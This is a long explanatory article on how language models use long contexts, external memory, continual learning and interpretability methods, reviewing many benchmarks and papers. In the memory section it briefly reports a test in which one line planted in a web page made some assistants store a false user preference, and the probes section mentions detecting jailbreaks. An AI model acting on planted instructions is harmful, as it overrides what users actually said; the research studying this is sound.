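Many leading models now accept about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* documentation lists this limit, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* reports the same for Google's September 2026 model. GPT-6.2 Astra has a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input.

These figures give the length at which the software stops accepting text. The effective context length, the amount of text a model can use reliably, may be much smaller. Chen and colleagues also tested ordinary models on finding inserted facts. The Qwen3 4B model on which they built their system found only 48% of them at 256,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-14B-1M, in which "1M" stands for a million tokens, had dropped to 90% at the same length.

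A model has no single effective context length, because it depends on the task and on how much loss of performance the tester tolerates. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe long-context tests in *Always-On Agents* as measuring whether a model can use what is already in its window. "Use" can mean anything from copying out a sentence to reconciling statements a user made months apart.

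### From finding a phrase to following a conversation

The best-known test is the needle in a haystack, which the engineer Greg Kamradt popularised in 2023. For example, the tester hides a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco in a long collection of essays, then asks the model what the best thing to do there is. The question repeats words from the hidden sentence, and attention easily matches a token in the question with the same token in the text, so a model can pass without understanding much of the question or the text.

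Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed this help in *NoLiMa*. In one example, the hidden sentence says that a character named Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The question gives the model no word to match, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. The researchers tested about a dozen models that accepted at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, most scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. The researchers define effective length as the longest text at which a model keeps at least 85% of its short-text score. For GPT-4o, that was 8,000 tokens, a sixteenth of the length it accepted.

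Combining facts is harder still, even when each one is easy to find. Suppose a user mentioned last year's repair costs in eight separate conversations and now asks for the total. If the model has a 95% chance of finding each cost, independently of the others, its chance of finding all eight is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Missing even one makes the total wrong. Errors over many steps compound in the same way, but here the model can miss a fact before it calculates anything.

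Questions about a whole conversation are also hard because facts change and statements conflict. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEAM, a benchmark of 100 generated conversations of up to 10 million tokens, with 2,000 questions about them. The questions test ten abilities, including putting events in order, using the latest version of a fact, noticing contradictions and summarising. For example, a user might say they have never used a certain program and later describe a problem with their old installation of it. If they then ask "Have I used this before?", the right answer is to point out the contradiction, but a search for the best-matching sentence would return only one of the two statements. Even models with windows of a million tokens did worse as the conversations grew longer.

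### Position and length

The accuracy of early long-context models depended on where in the prompt a fact appeared. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and 20 short documents, one of which contained the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right about 76% of the time when that document came first, 63% when it came last and 54% when it was in the middle. With no documents, it answered 56% correctly from what it had learned in training, so including the answer in the middle of the prompt did not improve its accuracy.

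The models in that study are obsolete. In 2025, Du, Tian and colleagues reported a more general problem in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They tested five models, including GPT-4o, on mathematics, programming and questions about texts, and lengthened the prompts with irrelevant material. Even when the models could still repeat the relevant passages exactly, their accuracy on the tasks fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the prompts grew, at lengths well within the models' context limits.

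Dilution is an obvious explanation. Attention weights always add up to 1, so irrelevant tokens take weight away from relevant ones. Suppose one relevant token has a comparison score 8 points above all the others. Its weight among n tokens is

e⁸ / (e⁸ + n − 1)

which is 75% for 1,000 tokens but only 3% for 100,000. To keep its 75%, its lead would have to grow from 8 points to 12.6.

But dilution cannot be the whole cause. Accuracy still fell when Du and colleagues replaced the irrelevant text with blank space, which should distract the model far less. It also fell when they blocked all attention to the irrelevant tokens. Distance does not fully explain the loss either, because accuracy dropped even when the relevant passage came directly before the question. One remaining possibility is that training includes few examples of reasoning so late in a text, but the experiments do not establish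 this.

Du and colleagues told the model to write out the relevant passages first and then solve the problem from them, which turns a long task into a short one. This partial remedy improved GPT-4o's results by up to 4% on a set of long-context tasks. The improvement supports the idea that the difficulty is in reasoning over a long prompt, not in finding the relevant passage.

### What the newest models have gained

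OpenAI now reports results on a test called MRCR, in which a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as eight requests for a poem about the same animal. The model must reproduce the answer to a particular one, say the sixth. Because all eight requests match equally well, the model has to keep track of their order as well as match words.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 100.0% with eight such requests in 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% in 512,000 to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. The older model's score fell by almost 18 points in the longer range, while the newer model's fell by less than 4. The score measures how closely the output resembles the original text, so 96.3% is not quite the share of requests that the model got right.

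A model that scores well on shorter contexts can do much worse at full length. Google reported two MRCR scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash, one covering all lengths up to 128,000 tokens and the other for a context of one million. For Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, the two scores were 77% and 26%. Google and OpenAI also group lengths differently, so their scores can't be compared directly.

Anthropic uses GraphWalks, a test in which the prompt lists the connections of a large network. The model has to name either the nodes that link directly to a given node or all those a certain number of links away, which requires following connections scattered across the prompt. Missing nodes and wrongly named ones both lower the score, which runs from 0 to 100. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's June 2026 system card, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the direct-link questions with a million tokens,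 but 79.4 on the multi-link questions. On the multi-link questions with 256,000 tokens, it scored 91.1. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 on them at that length and 68.1 at a million.

The best models of 2026 rarely fail to find an individual passage, even in very long texts or among near-copies. They have also become better at following a chain of facts, but they still do clearly worse at this as the text gets longer. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens in long tasks. Its window holds one million tokens, so such tasks must depend partly on notes or summaries kept outside the window.

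### Long conversations with pictures

*MEMLENS* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) has the most detailed comparison by type of question. It contains 789 questions about long conversation histories between a user and an assistant that include images. Part of the evidence is only in the images. For example, the text might mention "the bridge shown in the image", and only the image shows that it is the Golden Gate Bridge.

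Ren and colleagues tested 27 models that read the whole history, at 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. They also tested seven memory agents, which store a condensed version of the history and look up parts of it when asked a question. The table shows some of the results. "Several sessions" covers questions that combine facts from three to eight conversations, and "No answer" covers questions whose evidence they had removed, so the model should decline to answer.

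| System | All questions, 32K | All questions, 128K | Several sessions, 32K | Several sessions, 128K | No answer, 32K | No answer, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.1% | 52.0% | 32.2% | 29.4% | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.7% | 49.6% | 28.2% | 21.7% | 97.8% | 94.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.9% | 52.0% | 44.1% | 28.7% | 97.8% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 58.7% | 45.5% | 30.1% | 22.4% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
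| GLM-4.6V | 52.3% | 39.0% | 20.3% | 23.1% | 93.3% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.5% | 27.8% | 13.3% | 2.8% | 97.8% | 93.3% |
| Mem0 (memory agent) | 31.8% | 30.3% | 25.7% | 20.0% | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| MemOS (memory agent) | 30.3% | 31.3% | 22.9% | 22.9% | 68.2% | 81.8% |

Most of the loss in accuracy had already occurred at 32,000 tokens, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only two more points between 32,000 and 128,000. When Ren and colleagues supplied only the relevant facts and images, Gemini correctly answered 89% of the questions that depend on images, and GPT-5.4 answered 93%. GPT-5.4 also got every question that combines several sessions right, compared with 28% of all such questions in a history of 32,000 tokens. Some of this gap may come from the form of the evidence, since the short version stated the facts outright and the conversations mentioned them in passing. However, when Ren and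 colleagues supplied the complete relevant conversations and left out the rest, accuracy on these questions was again 90% to 100%.

The models can therefore add and compare, but they do so without all the facts they need. If a question needs five sessions and the model finds each independently, a 28% success rate corresponds to finding each one about 78% of the time, which would look respectable in a test with a single hidden fact.

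GLM-4.6V also declined to answer fewer of the unanswerable questions as the context grew, from 93% at 32,000 tokens to 30% at 128,000. A longer history contains more material that resembles an answer, and the model increasingly treated it as one. The strongest commercial models hardly had this problem.

Six of the seven memory agents stayed within 7 points of their initial score up to 256,000 tokens, because the amount of text they look up doesn't grow with the history, but their scores were low. Four of them could not process images and received automatic captions, which rarely contain the detail needed to answer a question. Some also used small models. Ren and colleagues tested the agents on only 195 of the questions, so a few answers can change the score for one type of question by ten points. The comparison shows how much these particular agents lose when they condense images, but it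 is weaker evidence against condensing a text-only history.

The test predates GPT-6 Astra and the Claude 5 models. These models would probably find more of the scattered facts, given their progress on MRCR and GraphWalks, but neither of those tests involves images or facts that a user mentions in passing.

### A hundred million tokens

Chen and colleagues tested their sparse-attention system on contexts far longer than any commercial model's window. They asked it questions from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries with matching passages, and added more and more irrelevant passages. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 5. The average score fell 8.8%, from 4.023 at 16,000 tokens to 3.669 at 100 million. The ordinary Qwen3 model on which the system is built scored below 1.5 by 512,000 tokens. On the task of finding inserted facts, the system scored 94.8% at a million tokens, and the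 ordinary model scored 24.7%.

This is strong evidence that the computation that attention requires need not limit how much text a system can search, but weaker evidence that a model can use 100 million tokens as it uses a short prompt. The answer to an MS MARCO question is usually in a single passage, so a system that processes documents separately loses little. The choice of test also favoured the system. A second stage of training, with longer contexts and cleaner data, raised its score on MS MARCO from 3.20 to 4.14, but by less than 0.1 on each of three other sets of questions.

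On MuSiQue, where each question requires linking facts from several documents, the system scored only 2.2 out of 5 with 1.4 million tokens. The best conventional search system in the comparison, which used a model with 235 billion weights, scored 2.6, so the difficulty is not limited to sparse attention. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method struggles when documents depend closely on one another. In a set of contracts, for example, one document might define a term, a second might change the definition, and twenty others might use it. The system can easily find each of the twenty, but it has processed them all without reference to the change.

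## Memory beyond the context window and learning after training

The word "memory" covers several things in language models. A model can recite the opening of *Hamlet* long after its training, and many chatbots retain a returning user's name, though critics often say that language models have no long-term memory. A deployed chatbot commonly has every kind of memory in this table except the last.

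| Kind of memory | Where it is | What changes it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the weights | Inside the model | Training | Lisbon is the capital of Portugal |
| Text in the context | In the current input | Every new message | Two messages ago, the user asked for a flat with three rooms |
| External memory | In files or a database outside the model | A program that writes notes | "The user lives in Lisbon" |
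| Lasting skill from experience | It would be in the weights | Learning from the model's own work | After a thousand invoices, the model recognises forged ones more reliably |

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares a large language model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. An external memory is like a notebook for this patient. It works for an address if someone writes the address down and later opens the right page, but whether it also works for a skill is disputed. The alternative is continual learning, which means updating a model's weights from new experience after training without losing old abilities.

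### One fact through an external memory

Suppose a user tells an assistant in March that she lives in Leeds. In June she mentions a move to Lisbon, and in September, in a new conversation, she asks for a dentist nearby. For the assistant to suggest dentists in Lisbon, a model or program has to select the June remark to keep, store it as a note, replace the note about Leeds, retrieve the new note in September and add it to the context. The model then has to apply the note in its answer.

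A memory system may never save a user's remark as a note. For example, a program that looks for sentences beginning "I live in" would miss "The removal van comes on Friday", which implies a move. More permissive selection lets in more errors. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), a language model that extracted facts accepted corrupted records that a set of fixed patterns had rejected, though the resulting harm was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Text that the user never wrote can also end up in the notes. In one test, *Remembered as Brief* (2026) planted a single line in a web page to tell the assistant that the user prefers short answers. Gemini and DeepSeek acted on it almost every time, while the models Luna and Haiku ignored it.

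Many systems store each note together with an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers that a small model computes so that texts on similar topics get similar lists. When a question arrives, the program computes its embedding q and compares it with the embedding n of every note:

similarity = (q · n) / (‖q‖ ‖n‖)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. The program then puts the best matches, often five, into the context.

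*AgentMemBench* (Cherif, 2026) compared embedding search with four other methods, including a window of recent messages, periodic summaries, and a graph of people, things and their relations. On LoCoMo, a set of long dialogues, embedding search had the right passage among its top five results 57.3% of the time, and no other method exceeded 0.5%. The graph came from simple extraction rules and the summaries from a compressed model with 7 billion weights, so better versions might do much better. Finding the passage was also only part of the task. Across three sets of dialogues, embedding search found the right passage 79.2% of the time, but the same small model's answers scored only 0.156 out of 1 for word overlap with the correct ones.

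Searching by similarity fails when the relevant note does not resemble the question. If the user asks which number to call when she smells gas, the answer depends on where she lives, but the question has little in common with the note "The user lives in Lisbon". *Keep It InMind* (2026) is a benchmark of such cases. Its links between facts about the user and later decisions come from public sources such as allergen guidance, travel rules and product recalls, so anyone can check them.

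Updating notes depends on the same kind of search. When a new fact arrives, the program typically fetches the most similar notes and uses a model to choose which to rewrite or delete. If the search misses the outdated note, that note stays unchanged. *StaleBench* (2026) tested one such system and found that a model answering from the retrieved notes was right 98.0% of the time when new facts gave their subject's full name. When they used a short form of the name, the search often missed the outdated note, and accuracy fell to 81.3%.

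Other memory software fails differently. According to *StaleBench*, Graphiti marks facts as outdated but ignores the marks when it reads the facts, and a later release of Mem0 no longer compares new facts with old ones. A product's score may therefore not hold for its next version.

A model may not use the right note even when it is in the context. In *When Does Memory Help?*, the current value was among the retrieved notes in 55 difficult episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) gave two models four statements, one of them the current fact. When the other three were unrelated, both models answered every question correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated fact lowered accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. The test was small, but all 50 answers that changed from right to wrong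 gave the outdated value.

The position of outdated information also affects answers, at least for small models. In *When Context Changes* (2026), a user states a new preference and also mentions the old one, explicitly described as past. Moving that mention closer to the question raised the share of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7% for Qwen2.5 7B. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers with the mention in either position.

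A model can also apply a note too widely. If a user once asked for short answers and now asks whether two medicines are safe together, a short answer may leave out the most important warning. *Remembered as Brief* reports that, in 100 scenarios, a stored preference for brevity removed such critical information, usually with no sign in the answer that something was missing. The effect was large for Gemini and small for Luna and Haiku, so storing preferences doesn't inevitably cause it.

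### When old notes do more harm than no memory

The simplest memory is append-only, meaning the program adds notes and never removes any. In *TEPA* (August 2026), Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues tested how this kind of memory performs when the facts change. Their simulated agent has to choose the right tool for each task. At first one tool works, and the memory fills with records of its success. Then, without notice, a different tool becomes the right one. After that change, the agent succeeded in 21.0% of tasks with append-only memory and 30.9% with no memory.

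Zhou and colleagues also give a condition for when this happens. Let ξ be the probability that a search returns an outdated note, η the probability that the agent follows it, and b the gain in accuracy from notes that are still correct. Memory does more harm than good if

ξ · η > b

The simulation used a fixed program instead of a language model, so it shows what happens if an agent acts on its notes but doesn't estimate how often a real model would. Poikarayil and colleagues' results suggest that η is roughly 55% for Qwen2.5 and 12% for Qwen3-14B. If a search returns an outdated note 60% of the time, the correct notes would have to add more than 33 points of accuracy to make the memory worthwhile for Qwen2.5, but only about 7 for Qwen3-14B.

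TEPA, the system that Zhou and colleagues propose, files each note under a key, such as "user, city of residence", and moves notes that newer evidence contradicts into an archive that ordinary searches skip. A note with s confirmations and f contradictions gets the score

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

and goes into the archive if the score is below 0.3 after at least five observations. By this rule, a note with 20 confirmations would survive 48 contradictions. TEPA therefore also archives a note once its recent success rate falls below 34%, as long as there are at least three outcomes to judge by. In the simulation, this raised the success rate after the change to 95.0%.

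For a plainly stated fact, overwriting the old value works as well as TEPA. In the part of the study that used a real language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both methods led to 89.0% correct answers, compared with 58.3% for append-only memory. TEPA scored 4.0% when questions required linking several facts. In a simulation of changing user preferences, it did no better overall than having no memory.

Overwriting works only if the new message states the fact that it replaces. The user's move to Lisbon also ends her commute across Leeds and makes her old gym useless, though she may never say so. In *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of such implied changes, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 55.2%, and most dedicated memory systems scored below 10%. Models did fairly well when two remarks were about the same thing, but poorly when a change to one fact affected another. Some could recognise that a note was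 outdated and still act on it.

*HorizonBench* (2026) tests a similar ability with preferences that change over a long history, but its results are less clear evidence of a problem with updating. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but by only 2.7 points on average. When they were wrong, they chose the outdated preference 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from picking a wrong option at random. They also scored low on unchanged preferences, with GPT-5 at 15.4%, so they had trouble finding the preference even when it hadn't changed. Guessing among the five options would give 20%, but scores can fall below that because the benchmark keeps only questions that five validators answered wrongly without the history.

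### Summarising old context

An agent's own work can also outgrow its context window. The usual solution, called compaction, is to have the model summarise the text so far and continue from the summary alone. This frees space and removes dead ends that might mislead the model, but anything the summary omits is lost unless the program has saved it elsewhere. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary can score well on general tests of recall and still omit the exact date or identifier needed for a later action.

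The timing of summaries matters as much as length. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to identify a mushroom from four clues, including a 1981 film and the name of its special-effects artist. After the agent had verified all four, a scheduled summary dropped them, and the agent guessed "Morel Mushroom" instead of "Medusa mushroom".

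Li and colleagues tracked a small Qwen3 model's answers to competition mathematics problems through 12 rounds of summarising to measure how often summaries did harm. After a summary, the model's answer changed from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times, so summarising helped on balance, but 40.4% of the changes were for the worse. Skipping every summary when the current answer was already right would have raised accuracy from 41.4% to 52.9%, but no real program can do this because it would need the right answer in advance.

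Li and colleagues' practical alternative is to ask the model at intervals whether it has just finished a part of the task or is in the middle of one, and to summarise only if it has just finished. This raised the score from 38.9% without summaries to 45.5%. Part of that gain may come from extra reasoning, since the model used about 48,000 tokens per question with summaries and 16,000 without. The results on web research are stronger evidence for the method, because it improved accuracy by 5 to 9 points while cutting the cost per question by 30% to 70%.

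### LongMemEval and its successor

LongMemEval, a 2024 benchmark, has 500 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant, with histories of 115,000 to 1.5 million tokens. The questions cover single facts, facts from several sessions, the order of events, and facts that changed. Cherif reports that accuracy in the original tests fell by 30% to 60% as the histories grew.

Its successor, *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), tests what an agent has learned about a workplace. It contains 451 questions that an experienced colleague could answer, based on records of agents working on websites such as an online shop and an office system. The questions cover page layouts, the steps of routine tasks and recurring pitfalls. Many of the answers appear only in records of failed attempts, so a memory that kept only successes would miss them.

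Each memory system reads the records and then selects evidence for each question. The same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, answers from that evidence, so differences in score come from the memory systems. Wu and colleagues built AgentRunbook-R and AgentRunbook-C, and Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

| Memory system | 25 million tokens | 115 million tokens | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0 |
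| Search of raw records | 42.8% | 38.1% | 0.1 |
| Search of raw records and notes | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0.2–0.3 |
| AgentRunbook-R: model-guided search of records, events and notes | 58.6% | 57.0% | 26–27 |
| Codex, with the records as files | 69.9% | 68.7% | 177–186 |
| AgentRunbook-C: Codex with instructions, an index and helper tools | 74.9% | 70.1% | 108–140 |

The best system averaged 72.5% across the two history lengths, compared with 48.5% for the best standard search. Its score fell by less than 5 points when the history became more than four times as long. It takes about two minutes per question because the coding agent opens files, follows leads and checks what it finds.

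Questions about traps remained difficult, with 48.3% correct on the shorter history and 44.9% on the longer one. Better retrieval might not help much. When Wu and colleagues gave Codex only the files that contained the answers, it got 89.7% of all questions right but 51.7% of those about traps.

### Learning from past attempts without new weights

Some agents store lessons as well as facts. After a task, the agent saves either the full record of what it did or brief advice such as "check the filter settings before searching". When the agent next faces a similar task, its software adds the saved text to the context, and the agent may do better without any change to its weights.

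Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested whether such agents use what they have saved. They altered the saved text and measured whether the agents' performance changed. They shuffled the steps in some records and replaced others with records from unrelated tasks. They also corrupted the short lessons, or replaced them with irrelevant ones or strings of meaningless symbols.

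Emptying the full records or replacing them with irrelevant ones usually caused a large drop in success, while tampering with the lessons mostly made little difference. Stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, showed the same pattern. One of the four agent designs, ReasoningBank, stores only lessons. Removing them lowered its success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with meaningless symbols hardly lowered it. The agent therefore benefited mostly from having some text in that place, and little from the text's content.

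Zhao and colleagues think the lessons are often too vague to guide a decision, and that models give more weight to the task in front of them. Some lessons also made agents fail at tasks they had completed without them. For the Qwen3 models, the most common reason was that the advice distracted them from the goal. In other cases, an agent expected a page to look as the lesson described and didn't check.

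The study is weaker evidence about question answering. On two sets of questions that require several facts, tampering with either kind of text changed little, probably because the model already knew much of what it needed. Wu and colleagues also found that adding notes to a plain search improved accuracy by about 8 points on both histories. But full records mattered more in their tests too. On the longer history, AgentRunbook-R's accuracy fell from 57.0% to 33.5% without the full records, but only to 49.9% without the notes.

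### Why new training overwrites old abilities

If written lessons have so little effect, the obvious alternative is to train the model further on its new experience. But training on new material can destroy old abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

A model with just two weights shows how this happens. It computes

y = w_1 · x_1 + w_2 · x_2

and has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, with both weights equal to 1. Now it has to learn a new example, in which x_1 is 1, x_2 is 0 and the right answer is 3. Training changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. Since x_2 is 0, w_2 stays at 1, and w_1 rises until it reaches 3. The new answer is correct, but the old question now gives 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

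The weights 3 and −1 would answer both questions correctly, but training on the new example alone never finds them, because nothing in that example shows that the old answer is getting worse. The two-weight model therefore forgets even though it has room for both answers. Behrouz and colleagues attribute forgetting to limited capacity, which forces a model to overwrite some weights to make room. Limited capacity can be a cause, but it doesn't explain the forgetting in this model.

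Mixing old examples into the new training data would stop the model from forgetting old tasks, but for a large language model this is expensive and requires access to the old data. Developers can instead penalise changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, as elastic weight consolidation (2017) does, or train only a few added weights, as LoRA does.

### The sleep framework

Google's method combines new weights with text that the model generates itself. Google Research presented it in October 2026 in *The sleep framework*, following the paper by Behrouz and colleagues. Between periods of taking in new text, the model goes through a "sleep" phase in which it receives little or no outside input and trains on its own output.

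The model has several blocks of weights that change at different rates. A fast block might change every 1,000 steps and the next, slower one every 10,000. Each change to the fast block can erase what it recently learned, so the system first passes that knowledge on:

1. It computes the fast block's new weights but does not use them yet.
2. It adds a small set of weights to the slower block.
3. It trains only this added set, until the model with the new fast weights gives the same outputs as the model did before the change.
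4. It switches to the new fast weights and clears the space in the fast block that earlier sleep phases had filled.

In this example, the fast block passes on its knowledge ten times before the slower block changes. The old version of the model acts as the teacher and writes the training texts. The new version must also continue texts that the teacher began, and is rewarded for matching them in meaning and wording.

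Behrouz and colleagues call the other part of sleep "dreaming". The model writes practice texts about new material and selects the most promising, along with a few at random. The system trains a separate copy of the model on each text and tests that copy. If the copy improves, the system rewards the model for writing that text, so the model learns to write more useful ones.

In one experiment, small models studied passages from the reading test SQuAD and then had to answer questions without seeing them.

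| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the passages | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method with self-written training texts | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Sleep, full version | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the models almost nothing they could use. Most of the gain came from dreaming. SEAL, the previous state of the art, already writes its own training texts, so the improvement over it is only 2 to 3 points. Even the full version answered more than half of the questions incorrectly. The answers are phrases in the passages, so a model with the right passage in its context would probably do far better.

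The results on forgetting are more encouraging. Models learned to translate two languages that were new to them, Manchu and Kalamang. When they learned one after the other, a model that relied only on its context lost most of its gains, while a model with three stages of consolidation translated almost as well as when it learned each language separately. Sleep also raised Qwen3 8B's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 73.8% to 79.2%. The best alternative method reached 76.6%.

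Behrouz and colleagues tested models with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights, and one test of abstract puzzles had only eight tasks. Over years of use, the reserve of new weights would presumably run out, because knowledge in the slowest block cannot be moved to a slower one. The framework is promising, but the experiments do not yet show that a company could keep a leading model learning from its users.

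### Can notes replace learning in the weights?

The case for notes and long contexts is partly practical. A developer can read a note, correct it, delete it when the user asks, and pass it on to a later model. None of this is easy with a fact that training has spread over billions of weights. Notes also don't put the model's existing abilities at risk. LongMemEval-V2 shows how much notes can help, since the best system raised the same model's score from 1.3% to 72.5% without changing its weights.

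Behrouz and colleagues object that whatever a model learns in its context disappears when the session ends. External memory answers this objection for anything someone has written down, but not for knowledge the model would need and fail to search for, as in the question about the smell of gas. Knowledge in the weights needs no search and takes up no space in the context, whereas the model has to reprocess a note every time it uses one.

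Skills are harder to capture in notes. Nobody can write down everything a good translator knows, and Zhao and colleagues' agents made little use even of the lessons they had. In one type of task in *ImplicitMemBench* (2026), a model picks up a rule, reads distracting material and then faces a situation where the rule applies. No model scored above 66% on the benchmark, compared with 100% for people, and adding an external memory did not reliably help. The tasks are only about 500 tokens long, so the rule was still in the context window when models failed to apply it. This counts against relying on notes, but it does not show that training on the same experience would have worked better.

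A supporter of notes can reply that the full records in Zhao and colleagues' study did change behaviour, and that longer context windows make room for more of them. Models with fixed weights already complete tasks that take people a week. But METR bases those task lengths on people new to the work, so the results provide little evidence about what an employee gains from a year in the same job. To compare notes with weight updates directly, researchers would have to give one leading model months of the same work under each approach. The evidence so far comes from different models and much shorter tasks.

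## What it means that a model is hard to interpret

A model is hard to interpret in the sense that nobody can fully explain why it gave one answer and not another, even when every number inside it is available. Anyone can read all 8 billion weights of a downloadable model such as Llama 3.1 8B, and a program can record every number the model computes on the way to an answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the difficulty to training, in which people design the procedure by which a model learns but not what it learns.

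### Secrecy, opacity and prediction

Opacity is different from secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their leading models, so outsiders cannot inspect them. Releasing the weights would end this secrecy, but the models would still be opaque, because even the companies' own researchers, who have full access, cannot fully explain what the models do.

Explaining an output is also different from predicting it. Anyone who has the weights can predict what a model will write by running it, apart from small rounding differences between servers, but this doesn't explain why the model writes it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state that Dallas is in, and the model correctly added "Austin". The model may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Or it may have learned from similar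 sentences in training that "Austin" comes next. Both processes would produce the same answer, but they would respond differently if someone changed "Texas" to "California" inside the model halfway through, so telling them apart requires examining the internal computation. Interpretability is the study of how this computation produces a model's behaviour.

### Three concepts in two numbers

The obvious place to start interpreting a model is its neurons. Besides attention, every layer has a part that processes each position in the text separately, using thousands of units called neurons that each compute one number. A typical neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. If every neuron stood for one concept, interpreting a model would be tedious but straightforward.

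The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular combination of numbers. Suppose a model has only two numbers in which to store three concepts. It can place them at equal angles around a circle:

Texas = (1, 0), cooking = (−0.5, 0.87), French = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a concept, the model multiplies the stored numbers by that concept's direction, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The table shows the results.

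| Concepts in the text | Stored numbers | Reading for Texas | Reading for cooking | Reading for French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cooking | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Texas and cooking | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings of −0.5 are interference from a concept that shares the same two numbers. When a text contains only one of the concepts, the model can remove the interference by treating negative readings as zero. With two concepts, each appears at half strength, and with all three they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together. This is true of most concepts, since few passages are about Texas, cooking and French at once. Real models have thousands of numbers per position, which leaves room for far more directions with less interference.

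The example also shows why single neurons are hard to read. The first stored number rises with Texas and falls with both cooking and French, so it has no single meaning. But superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons came to respond to several concepts even though there were enough for each concept to have its own.

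### Probes

If a concept is a direction, a researcher can look for that direction. To build a probe, the researcher collects texts with and without some property, records the model's internal numbers h for each, and trains a classifier such as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where p is the estimated probability that the text has the property. Training sets the direction w and the constant b.

Probes can work very well. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests to a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights. They used about 4,000 examples for training and nearly as many for a harder test. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, texts meant to get a model to do what it would otherwise refuse. Some harmless requests contained harmful text but only asked the model to repeat it in capitals or list synonyms. The probes were almost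 perfect, even on jailbreaks that were not in the training examples.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. In two of the models tested on rhyming couplets, for example, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, but changing the activity there hardly affected the rhyme. A probe also finds only what a researcher has thought to look for.

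### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for directions without anyone telling it which concepts to find. It takes the list of numbers h from one place in the model and rewrites it as a much longer list z, in which almost all entries are zero:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ReLU turns negative values into zero. A second step tries to reconstruct the original numbers from z:

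ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Training adjusts W_e, b_e, W_d and b_d to make the following sum as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i|

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active entries, and a larger λ increases the penalty. Each entry of z is a feature. In the two-number example, the ideal autoencoder would have three features and rewrite (0.5, 0.87) as one unit of Texas plus one unit of cooking.

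The features come without labels, so researchers infer what they represent from the passages that activate them. A feature that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" probably represents mathematics, and one that responds to "freind" and "recieve" probably represents misspellings. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) reports that an autoencoder typically has 16,384 to 262,144 features, far too many for people to check. Language models therefore write and grade the labels, although nobody has a set of correct labels to compare them with. Two features may also divide one concept arbitrarily, so that one responds to some mathematical terms and the other to the rest. Each looks sensible by itself, but someone who monitors only one will miss part of the mathematics.

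A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input accurately without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data generated from features they had chosen. Three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data.

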